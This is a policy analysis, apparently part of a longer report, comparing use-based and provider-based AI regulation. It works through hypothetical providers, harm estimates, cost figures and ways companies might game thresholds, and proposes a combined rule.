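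## The use rule and the provider rule applied to the same deployments

A use rule and a provider rule can cover very different parts of the same harm. Three imaginary companies illustrate this. Provider A is a very large AI company whose customers have 1,000 minor uses for its model, such as sorting invoices, and two serious ones. Provider B is a small firm with one clinical tool. Provider C is a big retailer that offers its suppliers AI tools for trivial jobs like naming products.

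| Provider | Revenue | Uses and expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | 1,000 minor uses at $50,000 each; two serious uses at $3 million each | $56 million |
| B | $20 million | One clinical use at $4 million | $4 million |
| C | $700 million | 50 trivial uses at $1,000 each | $50,000 |

Suppose a use rule applies to any use with expected harm of at least $1 million a year. It covers A's two serious uses and B's clinical tool, which together account for $10 million of the $60.05 million total, or 17%. A provider rule that applies to companies with revenue above $500 million covers $56.05 million, or 93%. But it misses B, whose tool has a higher expected harm than any other single use, and it puts duties on C, which accounts for almost none of the harm.

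The use rule does badly here because it never adds anything up. Each of A's minor uses is far below the threshold, but together they do $50 million of harm. Now suppose each of them does only $500 of harm a year, and everything else stays the same:

| | Minor uses at $50,000 | Minor uses at $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | $60.05 million | $10.55 million |
| Covered by the use rule | $10 million (17%) | $10 million (95%) |
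| Covered by the provider rule | $56.05 million (93%) | $6.55 million (62%) |

The use rule now covers more harm. The two rules cover the same amount when each minor use does $3,950 of harm a year. Which rule covers more therefore depends on how harm is spread across uses, and hardly anyone measures that. The example also puts every harm in dollars, which a real regulator could not do when some uses involve invoices and others involve patients.

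### What the data can show

Developers publish little about what happens to their models after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 the year before, though more than half of the indicators were new. The use of the models and its effects were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

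In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from an MIT tracker that rates ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a rating of 5.

The ratings only rank incidents by severity, so they cannot show whether small incidents did most of the harm. If an incident rated 5 is 100 times as bad as one rated 1, the 1,166 small incidents did more harm than the ten large ones. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the ten large ones did nearly nine times as much harm as the small ones. The tracker also counts incidents, not uses, so it cannot show how much harm a typical use does.

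Small harms are probably the most likely to go unrecorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes systemic underreporting of harm from AI and concludes that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm. A well-known OECD database draws on news reports, and journalists will cover a fatal mistake at a hospital but probably not an invoice tool that costs each of 1,000 firms $50,000 a year. A regulator with only these sources could not tell which version of Provider A it was dealing with.

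### Covering a harm does not prevent it

A rule covers a harm if it gives somebody duties concerning it. How much harm those duties prevent depends on two more things:

harm prevented = harm covered × share the company can affect × fraction of that share it removes

Suppose A and C can affect only 30% of the harm that the provider rule covers, because the rest comes from how customers set up their tools. If the duties remove half of that 30%, the rule prevents $8.4 million of harm. Suppose also that the companies responsible for the three serious uses can affect 80% of the harm from those uses, and that the duties remove half of that 80%. The use rule then prevents $4 million. The provider rule covers 5.6 times as much harm as the use rule but prevents only about twice as much. If A and C could affect less than about 14% of the harm, the provider rule would prevent less than the use rule.

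### Matching duties to control

Lawmakers should therefore give each duty to a company that can change the cause of the harm. In the earlier example of a hospital that uses a model to rank emergency patients, the causes could be:

| Cause | Example | Who can change it | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the model | The model misreads "no chest pain" as chest pain | The provider | Test for the flaw, fix it and warn customers |
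| Flaw in the integration | The tool relies on an outdated list of drug warnings | The company that built the tool, or the hospital | Test the finished tool where staff will use it |
| Misuse | A thief uses a nurse's login to search patients' records | The hospital, by controlling access; the provider, by detecting suspicious requests | Limit access, watch for abuse and report it |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reaches a similar division by treating an AI system as a stack of layers, from computing hardware to the records of what the system did. Whoever controls a layer would be liable for failures in it. A contract that named the hospital as owner of the whole system would not by itself make the hospital responsible for layers it could not control. This matters in practice because software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026)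 notes.

Experts also expect more of developers than of users. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They defined responsibility by who ought to act on a risk, who can, and who contributes to the harm. On a five-point scale of responsibility, the experts typically gave developers of general-purpose models, governments and other governance bodies a 4 or 5. They typically gave members of the public affected by AI a 2 or 3, although they considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. These ratings are opinions about 24 broad types of risk, so they cannot show who should fix a particular tool.

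Testing can often help determine who is responsible for a fault in a particular tool. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose running the same tests on the original model and on the customer's modified version. Their example is a chatbot that assesses people's eligibility for car insurance. If the original model discriminates too, its provider is responsible. If only the modified version discriminates, the problem lies in the data used to modify it, and the company that made the changes is responsible.

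Mixed results are harder to interpret. Suppose the original model wrongly rejects 2% of drivers over 70 and the modified version rejects 9%. The insurer's changes account for most of the difference, but the provider still has a flaw to fix. Some failures also occur only when parts that work alone are combined. A model might read 03/04 as March 4 while a hospital's records use it for April 3. The comparison would show a fault only in the hospital's version, even though a warning from the provider might have prevented it.

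*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility for such cases according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fairer than always blaming the last company to change something, but it takes longer and leaves more to argue about. Hacker and Holweg similarly make an exception to their own principle when a provider failed to give adequate warnings about a known limitation. The provider can then be liable for a problem that arises only in a customer's setting.

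A provider can also lose control of a model by letting people download it, because it cannot then recall every copy. Duties to prevent misuse must therefore apply before release, yet fewer than one in three of the provisions studied in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) apply at that stage.

### Three practical tests for a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests asking three questions about any quantity used as a threshold: when the company knows it, whether people can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. A use rule can depend on an estimate of harm, like the $1 million threshold in the example, or on a list of serious uses, like the EU's, and the answers are very different for the two.

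| | Provider's revenue | Expected harm of a use | List of serious uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When does the company know?** | When it closes its yearly accounts | Only roughly before launch | When it decides what the tool is for |
| **Can people measure it?** | Yes, under accounting rules | Not by any agreed method | Mostly, with disputes at the edges |
| **Can outsiders verify it?** | Yes, if they can see audited accounts | Rarely | Only if they can see the tool in use |

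The duties a rule can impose depend on when it starts to apply. A developer that crosses a threshold only after release, for example because its model has become popular, can no longer follow rules about how to choose that model's training data. A list of uses can apply earlier, because a hospital knows it is buying a triage tool before it starts using it.

A company can also skew its estimate of harm as easily as the electricity company can skew its estimate of blackout risk. If A's staff estimate the harm from one of its $3 million uses at $900,000, the rule doesn't cover that use. The California report cites New York City's hiring law as a warning about letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them.

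Revenue does best on all three questions, but the California report advises against ordinary measures of company size, which miss small developers like DeepSeek and catch big companies that barely use AI. The report recommends first choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule and then considering the practical questions. That order makes sense because B's revenue is easy to verify but doesn't measure how dangerous its clinical tool is. For the same reason, a use rule should start with a list and rely on estimates of harm only to adjust it.

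### Building a combined rule

The two rules fail on different deployments, so a regulator could combine them. The simplest starting point is baseline duties for large providers. A would test its model for common flaws, fix those it can, tell customers about the rest and give them a way to report failures. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the UK, argues that rules for frontier developers could make up for weaknesses in rules at the point of use. Developers are better placed to assess their models than customers, who may have less expertise and information. The threshold should count only revenue from general-purpose AI, so that C is exempt. This would reduce coverage by less than half a percentage point in either version of the example.

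The regulator would then add duties for serious uses, whoever supplies the model, covering B's clinical tool as well as A's two serious uses. The company that builds the tool would test it in its real setting, and the hospital would make sure staff could override it. If B had built its tool on A's model, A would still have to fix flaws in the model. Together, the two sets of duties cover more than 99% of the harm in both versions.

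That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because A's 1,000 minor uses would get only the baseline duties. The regulator needs a count of uses to find out whether those duties are enough. Customers would tell the provider what they use the model for, roughly how often, and whether a person checks the output. The provider would pass the totals for each type of use to the regulator. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* already recommends that deployers report to the provider. Customers with trade secrets could report directly to the regulator, as could those who downloaded the model and have no account with its provider.

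The regulator would also have to investigate a sample of the minor uses, because a count alone would not show whether each does $50,000 of harm or $500. If the harm is steady, 50 uses would be plenty. But if each use instead had a 1-in-100 chance every year of causing a $5 million loss, the average would still be $50,000, and a sample of 50 would include no losses in about 60% of years, assuming the losses were independent. The regulator would need about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss in a year. If the total turned out to be high, the regulator could give A stricter duties to find the shared causes, which would take far less work than inspecting 1,000 customers.

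Ratings also go out of date, so a serious incident or a major change should lead to a new one. Suppose a city council uses A's model to edit letters, then starts letting it decide who gets housing benefit. The provider and the model are the same, but the use now belongs on the list. Replacing the model, removing a human reviewer or handling ten times as many cases should also prompt a new rating. Ratings should also be able to fall, so that companies benefit from making a tool safer.

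Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to put on the list. The California report recommends starting with a narrow set of reportable events, because trivial reports have made useful ones hard to find in other reporting systems. Developers would have to report these events, and users could do so voluntarily. For serious uses, the hospital should have to report too, since the developer may never learn that a patient waited too long.

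### Proposals that come close

Hacker and Holweg's proposal is probably the closest. Under what they call *federated compliance*, the provider would test the general model and each customer would test its own version in its own setting. Customers making substantial changes would assess the risks beforehand, while those making minor changes would mostly just document them. Voluntary registers would list original and modified models. The proposal divides the work much as the combined rule does, but it is mainly about companies that modify models and does not add up the harm from many small uses.

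*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also focuses on modified models. It proposes starting with duties on the original developer, including some to limit risks from later changes. Regulators would monitor the companies that make those changes, and impose targeted duties on them only if those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This is sensible for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, which a customer might unlock by removing a safeguard. It would do little about a hospital that uses an unmodified model badly, a case the paper deliberately excludes.

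ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a US federal law, mainly covers the first step. It would apply only to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would check these developers regularly, and an incident or a whistleblower's report could prompt an extra examination. The plan sets no separate duties for the hospital or B.

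Among existing laws, South Korea's comes closer than most to connecting oversight of uses with oversight of providers, because its duties to assess and manage risk apply to both developers and deployers. In the United States, nothing connects the state laws on frontier developers with Colorado's law on decisions, so a failure that a Colorado landlord discovers does not have to be reported to the regulator that oversees the model's developer.

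### What the combined rule would cost

None of these proposals estimates the cost of the whole arrangement, so the numbers here are guesses. Suppose the baseline duties cost A $2 million a year, the added duties cost $300,000 for each of the three serious uses, and counting costs $500 for each of A's and B's uses. The total is about $3.4 million. To cover its cost, the rule would have to prevent about 6% of the harm in the first version of the example and 32% in the second.

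At $500 per use, counting A's minor uses would cost as much as all the harm they do in the second version. The count should therefore be very simple, perhaps a few questions when a customer opens an account. Keeping C under the baseline duties would be even more wasteful, because it would cost another $2 million a year to deal with $50,000 of harm.

The duties would also burden B more than A. Those for B's clinical tool would cost 1.5% of its revenue, while all of A's duties together would cost about 0.03% of A's. Hacker and Holweg suggest that small firms could use templates and codes of conduct instead of full testing, but would remain fully liable for harm. That seems reasonable for a small firm's office assistant, but it is a poor way to save money on B's tool, which has the highest expected harm of any single use. Hospitals that buy the tool could share the cost of testing it.

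Some drawbacks are harder to put in dollars. Williams and colleagues warn that developers who must prevent harm from customers' changes may become overly restrictive. A might refuse to serve clinics, including those where its model would save lives. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that the lines between developers, modifiers and deployers are often blurred, which makes it harder to divide responsibility and raises the cost of oversight. The combined rule depends on those lines, so regulators would spend part of their budget deciding who is a developer, modifier or deployer.

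Regulators might also run short of staff. ARI expects that government examiners could maintain the necessary expertise but probably couldn't carry out enough examinations, even though its plan covers only a handful of developers. Reports also take work to process. The California report cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber incident reports, though it expects the benefits to be far larger.

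### How companies could game it

A company could split a serious use into smaller ones. Toner and Fist, in an early summary of workshops on regulating frontier AI, note that US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some people break up large transactions to stay below that amount. A company could likewise describe a $3 million use as four separate uses of $750,000 each.

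The count would instead give companies a reason to merge uses. Company A could report its 1,000 minor uses as a single "office assistant" to make its reach look small. The regulator should therefore also ask for the number of requests, which stays the same whether uses are split or merged. It should also treat tools that serve the same purpose for the same customer as one use.

Providers could try to use their contracts to avoid their duties. Provider A might forbid all medical uses in its terms while selling access to B, whose only product is a clinical tool. The ban should not relieve A of its duties if A's own records show what B is doing.

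A provider accused of discrimination could also undermine the comparison between original and modified models by quietly correcting its original before anyone tested it. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where providers would deposit original versions. If a provider had not deposited its model, the law would presume that the original was at fault until the provider showed otherwise. The provider could give its evidence to a neutral third party in confidence, without publishing the model. Courts would probably need new legislation to apply this presumption.

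Reporting an incident could bring a higher rating and more duties, so the easiest trick is not to report it. The California report notes that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines, and suggests protecting people who report. A regulator could waive penalties for prompt reports and compare the reports with complaints from patients and staff. It should also be suspicious of perfect records. Even at a failure rate of 0.01%, the hospital's triage tool would produce about seven bad rankings a year, so a hospital that reports none is probably missing or hiding them.
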